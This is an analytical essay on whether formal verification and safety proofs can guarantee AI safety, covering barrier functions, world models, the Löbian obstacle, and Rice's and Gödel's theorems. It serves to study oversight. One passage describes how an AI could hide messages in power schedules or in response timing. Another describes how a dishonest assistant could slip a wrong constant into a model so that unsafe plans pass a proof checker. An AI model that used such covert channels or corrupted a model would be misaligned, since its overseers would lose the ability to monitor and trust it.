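For the train, people found the right claim to prove by thinking about stopping distances. More complicated machines may have no such formula that anybody knows. A barrier function plays the same role, and a computer can search for one. It is a function h of the system's state with three properties:

```
h ≥ 0 in every starting state
h < 0 in every unsafe state
whenever h = 0, some permitted action keeps h from falling
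```

If the controller takes that action whenever necessary, h never becomes negative, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. The train's barrier function is e − x − v²/(2B), which stays constant under full braking.

One can train a small neural network to represent the barrier function h and use a verifier to check the three conditions for every state. If a condition fails, the verifier returns a counterexample for further training. Suppose the network learns h = e − x − 10v. At 30 metres per second with 300 metres left, h is 0, so the state counts as safe, but the train needs 450 metres to stop. Even under full braking at B = 1, h falls at a rate of 20, so the verifier rejects the function. It would accept e − x − 100v for any speed up to 100 metres per second, but that function requires two kilometres at 20 metres per second, ten times the distance the train needs to stop.

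Finding a good barrier function takes many attempts, while checking one involves only the few quantities that describe the machine. The check must cover infinitely many states, though, so it can be hard for machines with many moving parts. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, cites Fossil 2.0, a tool that constructs such certificates automatically. AI will probably make the search easier still, but the third condition uses the model's equations, so a barrier function for dry rails does not guarantee safety on wet ones.

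### Can anyone model biology and people?

Trains are much simpler than the systems behind most fears about AI. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs won't give strong guarantees about such systems. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a similar case in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He develops a widely used tool for testing programs and says he likes formal verification, but he thinks its supporters claim too much for it. Nora Ammann, who later became director of ARIA's programme, replied to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that large models' weights are intractable, but disagrees with him about theorems on what a system's outputs do to the world.

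DNA synthesis is the main test case. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted synthesis machines to require a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating an entire human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

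Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. To show that a virus can't infect anyone, one could compare each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would not require predicting how often a patient coughs. She admits that the test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and that the full system she imagines is too hard for current capabilities.

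This is a good answer to the claim that only a full simulation would do, but it relies on a new assumption, that checking pairs is enough, which somebody has to show. The herpes simplex virus, for example, uses several of its proteins together to enter cells. DNA can also code for a toxin instead of a virus. Nobody has shown that a model of infection errs on the safe side, as the train's model does for reasons that anyone can follow.

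A comment under the essay, evidently by Omohundro, gives a simpler answer. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. An engineer could realistically prove that. The board would then make all the biological judgements, which is a real retreat from the hope expressed in the 2023 paper for designs that are "provably safe for humans".

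Ammann concedes more where people are involved. She doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She also limits it to AI systems that can't discover and exploit new physical principles, because no model would include those. She prefers to apply it to electricity grids, supply chains and similar systems, in which the behaviour of large numbers of people averages out.

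A clever system could still try to influence people through its answers, for example by hiding a message in a power schedule. Ammann would require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. But most tasks have many acceptable answers. If 1,000 schedules are equally good, the choice among them can carry about 10 bits, and a new schedule every five minutes adds up to almost 2,900 bits a day. To prevent this, the operators would need a fixed rule for choosing among equally good schedules. Even then, another commenter notes, the system could send signals through the time it takes to answer. This defence works for narrow tasks with a precise definition of the best answer, which conversation lacks.

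### How good do the measurements have to be?

Dickson also objects that a model needs detailed data about the current state of the world. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, and a whole brain is about a million times larger.

Ammann replies that a model needs complete data only if it has to make exact predictions. In the train example, if the train's position is uncertain by 10 metres, the monitor can require 10 extra metres to cover the worst case. An uncertainty of 1 metre per second in its speed adds another 20.5 metres. Poor data make the guarantee more conservative, but it still holds as long as the stated limits on the errors are right.

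This answer fails where small errors grow quickly. If an error doubles every two days, it is more than 32,000 times larger after a month, and the resulting bound is too loose to be useful. Ammann accepts this limit and excludes chaotic systems. The first comment under her essay, apparently by Hatfield-Dodds, goes much further and calls it "risible" to claim that useful approximations of this kind are feasible. That is too strong a claim about trains, but nobody has yet produced a counterexample for the dangers of advanced AI that worry people most.

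Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes predicting what usually happens from predicting what would happen if conditions changed. Suppose records show few serious crashes in fog because drivers slow down. A model trained on those records may predict that fog is safe, and a verifier could then prove from that model that a self-driving car can safely keep its speed in fog. Zou's remedy includes a system that keeps checking whether its assumptions still hold.

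A controller that searches for the best plan makes such errors more dangerous. A grid model might be right about 990 of 1,000 schedules but wrongly treat the other 10 as safe because it leaves out a part that overheats. Those 10 may well be the cheapest, since they push the equipment hardest. If so, a controller that picks the cheapest schedule with a valid proof will choose one of them every time. The model would then be wrong about every schedule the operators use, despite being right about 99% of all schedules, so engineers can't take the 0.99 in the first calculation from an average test score.

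### Is this the machine that the proof describes?

Another of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal tools to check its landing software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. He also asks how anyone with a perfect proof about a device would know that the device in front of them matches the one described in the proof.

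Part of the gap is closing. ModelPlex monitors use exact real numbers, which computers can't handle quickly. Platzer describes a tool called VeriPhy that turns the monitors into machine code through a chain of proofs and handles the arithmetic safely. The proofs stop at the processor, so people still have to trust the chip and the sensors.

Ammann would use cryptography to tie a certificate to a particular system, but accepts that people must also be able to trust the hardware. Cryptography can show that a program hasn't changed since it was verified, but it doesn't detect a manufacturing fault or a hidden circuit that the proof's model leaves out. This answers only part of Dickson's objection. The unanswered part matters most for agreements between rivals, since each side would have to trust chips in the other's possession. Ammann includes verified hardware among the things that still have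 to be built.

Manufactured devices have one big advantage over cells and people, because manufacturers build them to match a design. A chip that behaves differently from its design is defective, and the owner can replace it, whereas a model that doesn't match the behavior of a human cell is wrong.

### Would simpler measures be enough?

Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only replaces the safety problem with the problem of showing that the model is good enough. He would rather people list the dangers directly and explain why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

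Ammann answers, as Dalrymple and colleagues did, that a formal model at least lets people inspect its assumptions. This is convincing for the train. A list of dangers might include wet rails, but only the model shows that they increase the stopping distance from 200 metres to 250. The model also gives engineers something to monitor.

For a chatbot, her concessions leave little of her position to defend, so people have to use tests, lists of dangers and other informal methods. For DNA synthesis, the list of permitted sequences is a fairly simple safeguard. The machine's owner could enforce it with ordinary software, and a proof would mainly help against an attacker who could find any flaw in that software.

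The comment apparently by Hatfield-Dodds adds that runtime monitors would be pointless if anybody really had a guarantee. This is wrong about the method, because the guarantee holds only under a condition, and the monitor checks part of that condition. But it is a fair complaint about the name "guaranteed safe". Another commenter, who works on the approach, also calls the name a misnomer and prefers to think of the approach as several imperfect layers of protection.

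### Who writes the model?

Dickson accepted that AI would help prove theorems, but expected most of the difficulty to remain in modelling and specification. Ammann expected AI to help with those too, by drafting models and finding surprising consequences for experts to examine. The proofs about xv6 and Signal support their shared view that AI can help prove theorems. They are weaker evidence that it can help with modelling and specification, because the models they needed describe processors and programs, whose designers had already written down most of the rules. ARIA dropped the demonstrations that would have tested Ammann's claim on physical systems.

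She doesn't want AI to write models unsupervised, because a mistaken or dishonest assistant could introduce errors. An error can be as small as one wrong number. If an assistant enters the train's braking deceleration as 1.2 metres per second squared instead of 0.7, the calculated stopping distance from 20 metres per second drops from 286 metres to 167. More plans then have valid proofs, which a proof checker will accept.

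## Do the theorems of Gödel, Löb and Rice rule out verified AI?

Some researchers argue that even if people had the right specification and an accurate model of the world, logic itwould still prevent them from verifying an advanced AI system. Kurt Gödel and later logicians proved that no theory or algorithm can settle every question about what programs do. These theorems limit every possible prover, so better AI won't overcome them. But people can still prove a great deal about programs, and the theorems cause the most trouble in a fairly special case, when a system has to justify its own methods of proof.

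### An agent that relies on its own proofs

Imagine a controller for the power grid that acts only when it has proved, in some theory T, that the action is safe. T includes arithmetic, so it can also express facts about proofs. Write □S for "T proves S". The controller now wants to install a faster successor that follows the same rule. From the successor's code, it can prove that the successor will take an action a only if □Safe(a). To conclude that the successor's actions will be safe, it also needs a reflection principle, a statement inside T that whatever T proves is true:

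```
□Safe(a) → Safe(a)      for every action a
```

This looks harmless, but in 1955 Martin Löb proved the following for every sentence S:

```
if T proves  □S → S,  then T proves S
```

When S is Safe(a), if T proves the reflection principle for every action, then T proves that every action is safe, including cutting off all the hospitals. Such a theory is useless to the controller. The controller therefore can't justify its successor this way in any useful theory, even though the two reason in exactly the same way. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

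Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory containing arithmetic proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves □S → S but doesn't prove S. Then adding "S is false" to T gives a consistent theory, T′. T′ proves that S is false and that □S implies S, so it also proves that □S is false, meaning that T doesn't prove S. But T′ is consistent exactly when T doesn't prove S, so T′ proves its own consistency. This contradicts Gödel's theorem, so T must prove S.

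An agent that reasons about its own choices can also choose badly because of Löb's theorem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It looks for a proof that taking the 5 would bring more money than taking the 10. If it finds one, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Let S be "if the agent takes the 5 it gets $5, and if it takes the 10 it gets $0". If the agent found a proof of S, it would take the 5. The first half of S would then be true, and so would the second half, because an implication with a false condition is always true. T can therefore prove that if S is provable, then S is true, and by Löb's theorem T proves S. An agent that searches long enough finds the proof and takes the $5. Its logic is valid, but it chooses badly because it uses an ordinary "if" to compare choices when only one of them will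 happen.

A gatekeeper that checks each proof avoids the self-trust problem. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, points out that a machine can always get the proof from its assistant and check it. The machine has then proved Safe(a) itself, so it needs no reflection principle. The people who run the gatekeeper still have to believe that T is sound, but their reasons can come from outside T. The self-trust problem returns when a proof is too long to check, or when the controller must approve a successor before the successor has written any proofs.

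### Approving a successor with a weaker theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor that uses the same standard to approve its own successors, as copies of one tile can cover a floor of any size. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that, for agents that rely on logic, this requires a formal proof that whatever the later agents conclude will be true.

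The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. Set theory proves that all theorems of ordinary arithmetic are true, so an agent that uses set theory can approve one that uses arithmetic. More generally, we can start with arithmetic as T₀ and form each further theory by adding the statement that everything the previous one proves is true. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can then replace itself 100 times. Each version can prove slightly less than the one before, which is a drawback if the goal is to build more capable systems. For a power grid, this loss may hardly matter, since proofs about power lines need very little of this strength.

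Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a chain that never runs out. Let C(n) mean "the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory". The theory Uₙ consists of arithmetic and the axiom

```
C(n)  →  everything Uₙ₊₁ proves is true
```

For any particular n, a calculation confirms C(n), provided set theory is consistent. An agent that uses U₀ can therefore approve one that uses U₁, which can approve one that uses U₂, and so on forever. Every theory in the chain is consistent if set theory is. However, U₀ proves that some number encodes a contradiction in set theory, while also proving, for each specific number 0, 1, 2 and so on, that it does not encode one. An agent that uses U₀ therefore holds at least one false belief if set theory is consistent.

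Such a chain can also lead agents to put off a task forever. Suppose the controller must repair an old power line but can do it on any day. Each morning it proves that its next version will either repair the line or pass the job to a version that gets it done, so it leaves the job for tomorrow. Every later version does the same, and no version repairs the line. In a chain that counts down from T₁₀₀, the last version can't pass the job on.

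Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed this work in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). They observed that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. An agent therefore has to reason about a smarter successor in general terms, such as "whatever the successor does, it will first have proved that the action is safe". They considered proof-based agents the best formal model of such reasoning at the time, but thought it unlikely that real agents would base everything on proofs. They left open how an agent should reason in this way under uncertainty.

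### Weaver's assertible sentences

Weaver shows that it isn't enough to let a machine act on a proof of □Safe(a) as well as on a proof of Safe(a), even though the machine could then rely on an assistant's report without seeing the proof.

Suppose the machine is allowed to act only if A(n) holds for every number n. It might prove "for every n, T proves A(n)" but be unable to prove "for every n, A(n)". For example, let A(n) be "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in T". If n doesn't encode such a proof, a calculation shows this, so T proves A(n). If n does encode one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). T can carry out this argument for all n at once, but proving "for every n, A(n)" would mean proving T's own consistency. The machine may also prove "either a is safe, or T proves that a is safe" without being able to prove either half.

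Weaver adds a new term to the theory, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. If A holds, A is assertible, and if A(n) is assertible for every n, then so is "for every n, A(n)". The theory has no rule for inferring A from "A is assertible", because that would bring back a contradiction. For sentences that contain the new term, Weaver also gives up the law that either a sentence or its negation holds. The resulting system proves that all its own theorems are assertible. A machine that may act whenever "a is safe" is assertible can therefore rely on an assistant that uses the same system, and can also act in both of the difficult cases.

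Weaver proves that if the underlying theory is sound, the system never proves a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible. This is a real safeguard, but the proof is carried out outside the system. All of Weaver's rules would still hold if every sentence were assertible, including "it is safe to cut off the hospitals". The machine therefore can't establish that assertible claims are true. Its designers have to believe that they are, and program the machine to act on them. It is sensible to rely on the designers for this, but it means the machine hasn't justified its successor on its own.

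### A reflection principle in HOL4

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a reflection principle in a working proof assistant, HOL4, and described it in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). They assume that a large cardinal exists, which is an infinity so big that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove there is one. With it they construct, inside HOL4's logic, a model in which all the axioms of that logic hold. Anything the logic proves is then true in the model. Their tool also proves that a given sentence φ has the same meaning inside the model as outside it. This gives

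```
a large cardinal exists   →   ( HOL proves φ  →  φ )
```

This is compatible with Löb's theorem because "HOL proves φ" refers only to proofs that don't use the large cardinal. The agent's theory is stronger than the successor's, just as set theory is stronger than arithmetic. Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals for a system that replaces itself repeatedly.

Their paper supplies a tool but doesn't use it to verify an AI system. The trusted base also includes the assumption that the cardinals exist, which nobody can prove from the usual axioms. This seems a minor worry compared with the risk that a model of the brakes ignores wet rails.

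*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Löb's theorem restricts what an agent can prove, but an agent could still consider it very likely that its successor's conclusions are true. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would tile, but the paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

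Designers may also not need to solve the problem in full. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Seeking Collaborators* asks how much the obstacle matters if designers accept a "fixed meta level", a part of the system that never changes. If people keep T and the proof checker fixed and let the AI improve everything else, they can require an ordinary safety proof for each new version. The AI then can't improve the logic people use to judge it, but it's hard to think of an application that would suffer much from that.

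### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties of programs' behavior, as opposed to their code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, checks whether each is the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't. The safe stays closed forever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which is still unknown. Replacing the search with any other program M gives "run M, and if it finishes, open the safe". An algorithm that could always tell whether the safe stays closed could therefore tell whether any program M ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that.

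Rice's theorem therefore rules out an algorithm that correctly decides, for every program, whether it is safe. People can still prove particular programs safe, as they have done for the maximum function, seL4 and CompCert. An algorithm can also answer "proved safe" for some programs and "don't know" for the rest, though the rest will always include some safe programs. Gödel's work implies that for any sound theory there are safe programs whose safety can't be proved in it, but a developer who can't prove a program safe can write a different one.

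Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, draw this conclusion for AI. They describe a filter that makes any program M safe if M always halts. Let J be a function that decides whether an output o is acceptable for an input i:

```
filtered(i)  =  M(i)        if J(i, M(i)) approves
                fallback    otherwise
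```

If J always approves the fallback, everything the filtered program returns is acceptable, whatever M does. If M was already safe, the filtered program gives the same answers as M. The filtered program's safety can be proved in two lines, even if nobody can prove M safe. For requirements that a computer can check one output at a time, Rice's theorem therefore doesn't prevent a developer from building a provably safe program, and the only added requirement is the time needed to run J. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining J.

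They also propose building AI systems entirely from parts and operations that people have proved safe. This works well for halting, because if every layer of a network takes a fixed number of steps, so does a stack of layers. But many properties don't carry over so easily. For example, two schedules might each put 60 megawatts on a power line that can carry 100, and combining them would overload it. Engineers therefore need a proof for every way of combining the parts, as well as for the parts themselves.

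Stronger claims often rest on the mistaken assumption that if one question about a system is undecidable, every question about it is. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will show undecidable and unpredictable behaviour. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program that runs whatever code a user types in will finish running that code. But if the program has no instruction for using the network, it's easy to prove that it will never send a message over the network.

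### Finite, but far too large

Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, and it doesn't apply to a trained network that reads inputs of limited length and takes a fixed number of steps on each. In principle, one could run such a network on every input and check every answer, so whether it meets a checkable specification is decidable. In practice, nobody could check more than a tiny fraction of the inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that reads at most 1,000 at a time has 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, full-length inputs, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

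In practice, verification depends on whether a short proof exists, as it does for the maximum function. Neither Rice's theorem nor the finite number of inputs settles whether a particular network has one.

An AI agent that writes and runs programs and keeps notes on a disk is closer to the machines in Turing's theorem. A real disk is finite too, but Pérez-Acle shows that any checker correct for every machine with m bits of memory sometimes needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps.

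### A rulebook that misses some safe programs

Pérez-Acle's main theorem is about a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant. It may accept or reject a program only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The theorem gives the following answers for three rules, where "confirm" means that one fixed procedure eventually identifies every program of that kind and never makes a false identification:

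| Rule | Can the gatekeeper confirm all violations? | Can it confirm all compliant programs? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever secret the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program opens the safe, a record of the run up to that step proves it. But a request that has gone unanswered for a year might still get an answer tomorrow, so no finite record proves that it never will. Compliance can still be proved for some programs, despite the answers in the last column. For example, induction proves that the maximum function answers every request.

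For any given sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle also constructs a safe program that the rulebook can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. Because the rulebook is sound, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever and the safe stays closed. The program's code is only slightly longer than the code that checks the certificates. The gatekeeper will never approve this program, but the program has no practical use.

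A time limit changes the answers, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for that long and observe what it does. However, no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case, because a program could run a faster checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. This argument doesn't apply to a gatekeeper that may reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, which runs small extension programs inside an operating system's kernel and admits only those that its verifier can prove safe.

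The theorem's assumptions fit real agents fairly well, since agents write code in languages that can express any computation, though usually under a time limit. The theorem's consequences are mild, as Pérez-Acle stresses, because a gatekeeper only needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. Proof-carrying code provides such a list if the programs people need come with proofs.

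Simulations suggest that hard cases are rare unless somebody looks for them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a very simple machine and found that 1.6% of those that could be classified were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, running each for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, while running each for 128 steps missed none. However, random programs are a poor guide to what an AI agent would write, and a hostile agent could wait longer before doing anything unsafe.

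### Can a safety proof survive self-modification?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the much stronger claim that only narrow AI can be certified safe once and for all. Responding to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, but argues that an AI system that rewrites itself needs a guarantee for every finite configuration it might become.

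Here Gumbau Mezquita uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list exactly those first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. Finite lists and computer networks are examples of such structures. The theorem rules out a method that works for all sentences, just as Rice's theorem rules out one that works for all programs. People can still prove that a particular sentence is true in every finite structure. For example, the correctness proof for the maximum function covers non-empty lists of every finite length.

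The theorem about self-modification concerns an update rule that takes any program and returns its next version. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that the rule is "disruptive", meaning, among other things, that it turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. No algorithm can then decide, for every program, whether the update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof, which seems correct, applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status.

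But the assumption excludes the update rule a careful developer would choose, which installs a new version only if it comes with a safety proof in T and otherwise keeps the old one. If T is sound, this rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one. Löb's theorem prevents the system from using T to prove T sound, but people who have other reasons to trust T can rely on the rule. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting updates avoids the theorem but takes away some of the system's capacity for self-improvement.

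A system that keeps changing can have a lasting guarantee even if its update rule is disruptive. Suppose a program is safe if it answers every input with an even number. The system starts as a program that always answers 2, and each update adds 2 to its answer. Its versions answer 2, 4, 6 and so on, so it never stops changing, and induction proves every version safe. The same rule might turn a program that always answers 0 into one that always answers 1, which would make the rule disruptive. The proof would still hold, because this system never answers 0.

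Gumbau Mezquita also argues that an AI capable of supervising a general AI would itself need a supervisor, and so on without end. This is a reasonable objection to a supervisor that has to predict everything the other system will do, but it doesn't apply to a proof checker, which doesn't have to predict anything.

A final theorem in the paper states that every "bounded verification scheme" can be fooled by a system that keeps changing. Such a scheme is defined as checking only a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, so it is a form of testing. The paper shows that a system could pass every test and misbehave on the next input. The theorem doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the code and checks an induction proof, because that isn't a bounded scheme.

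### Are safe networks too rare, or too hard to check?

Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that several independent proofs show that safe, highly capable AI is impossible. The best supported result is that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is coNP-complete. This is the counterpart of the NP-completeness result for finding violations in networks, so it applies well to real networks.

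The complexity theorem assumes that a verifier must handle the worst case, and Yao defends this by arguing that a capable AI system will search for rare situations in which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to want a guarantee for the worst input, but the theorem is about the worst network, and developers choose which network to train and deploy. They can train one that is easy to verify, as with the antibiotic controller, and reject any network whose verification runs out of time. Whether the remaining networks are capable enough is an open question.

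Another of Yao's theorems is false as stated. According to it, the safe settings of a ReLU network's weights have measure zero, so randomly chosen weights would be safe with probability zero. Suppose a network has a single weight w and computes ReLU(wx) for x between 0 and 1, and call it safe if its output never exceeds 1. Every w up to 1 is safe. Yao's proof sketch assumes that a small change can always make a safe network unsafe, but this is true only at the edge of the safe region. If w is 0.5, for example, a small change leaves the network safe. The paper's own experiment fits this counterexample better than the theorem. Yao sampled 50,000 simple policies at random, and 186 of them (0.372%) had a probability of harm below the chosen limit of 1%.

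Yao also counts possible behaviours. With four yes-or-no inputs there are 65,536 functions that return yes or no, and if exactly one is safe, a random choice is almost certain to be wrong. But if only one of the 16 input combinations is dangerous and the safe answer to it is "no", half the functions are safe. Correct programs are also extremely rare among random strings of code, but programmers still write them because they don't choose code at random.

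Another argument is that a system needs about a million independent examples to learn about a one-in-a-million disaster. This is roughly right for a system that learns only from random experience, but the engineers who calculated the train's stopping distance didn't need to observe any crashes.

Yao's most interesting argument, which isn't a theorem about computation, is that people use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, yet making the resulting system safe would require exactly such a list. But the rules for doing a task well can be much harder to write than the limits a system must respect. The requirement that the car stay within 3 units of the centre, for example, doesn't list the right steering response to every crosswind. Yao's argument is much harder to answer for a chatbot that mustn't help anyone build a weapon, because nobody has found a comparably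 simple requirement for that.
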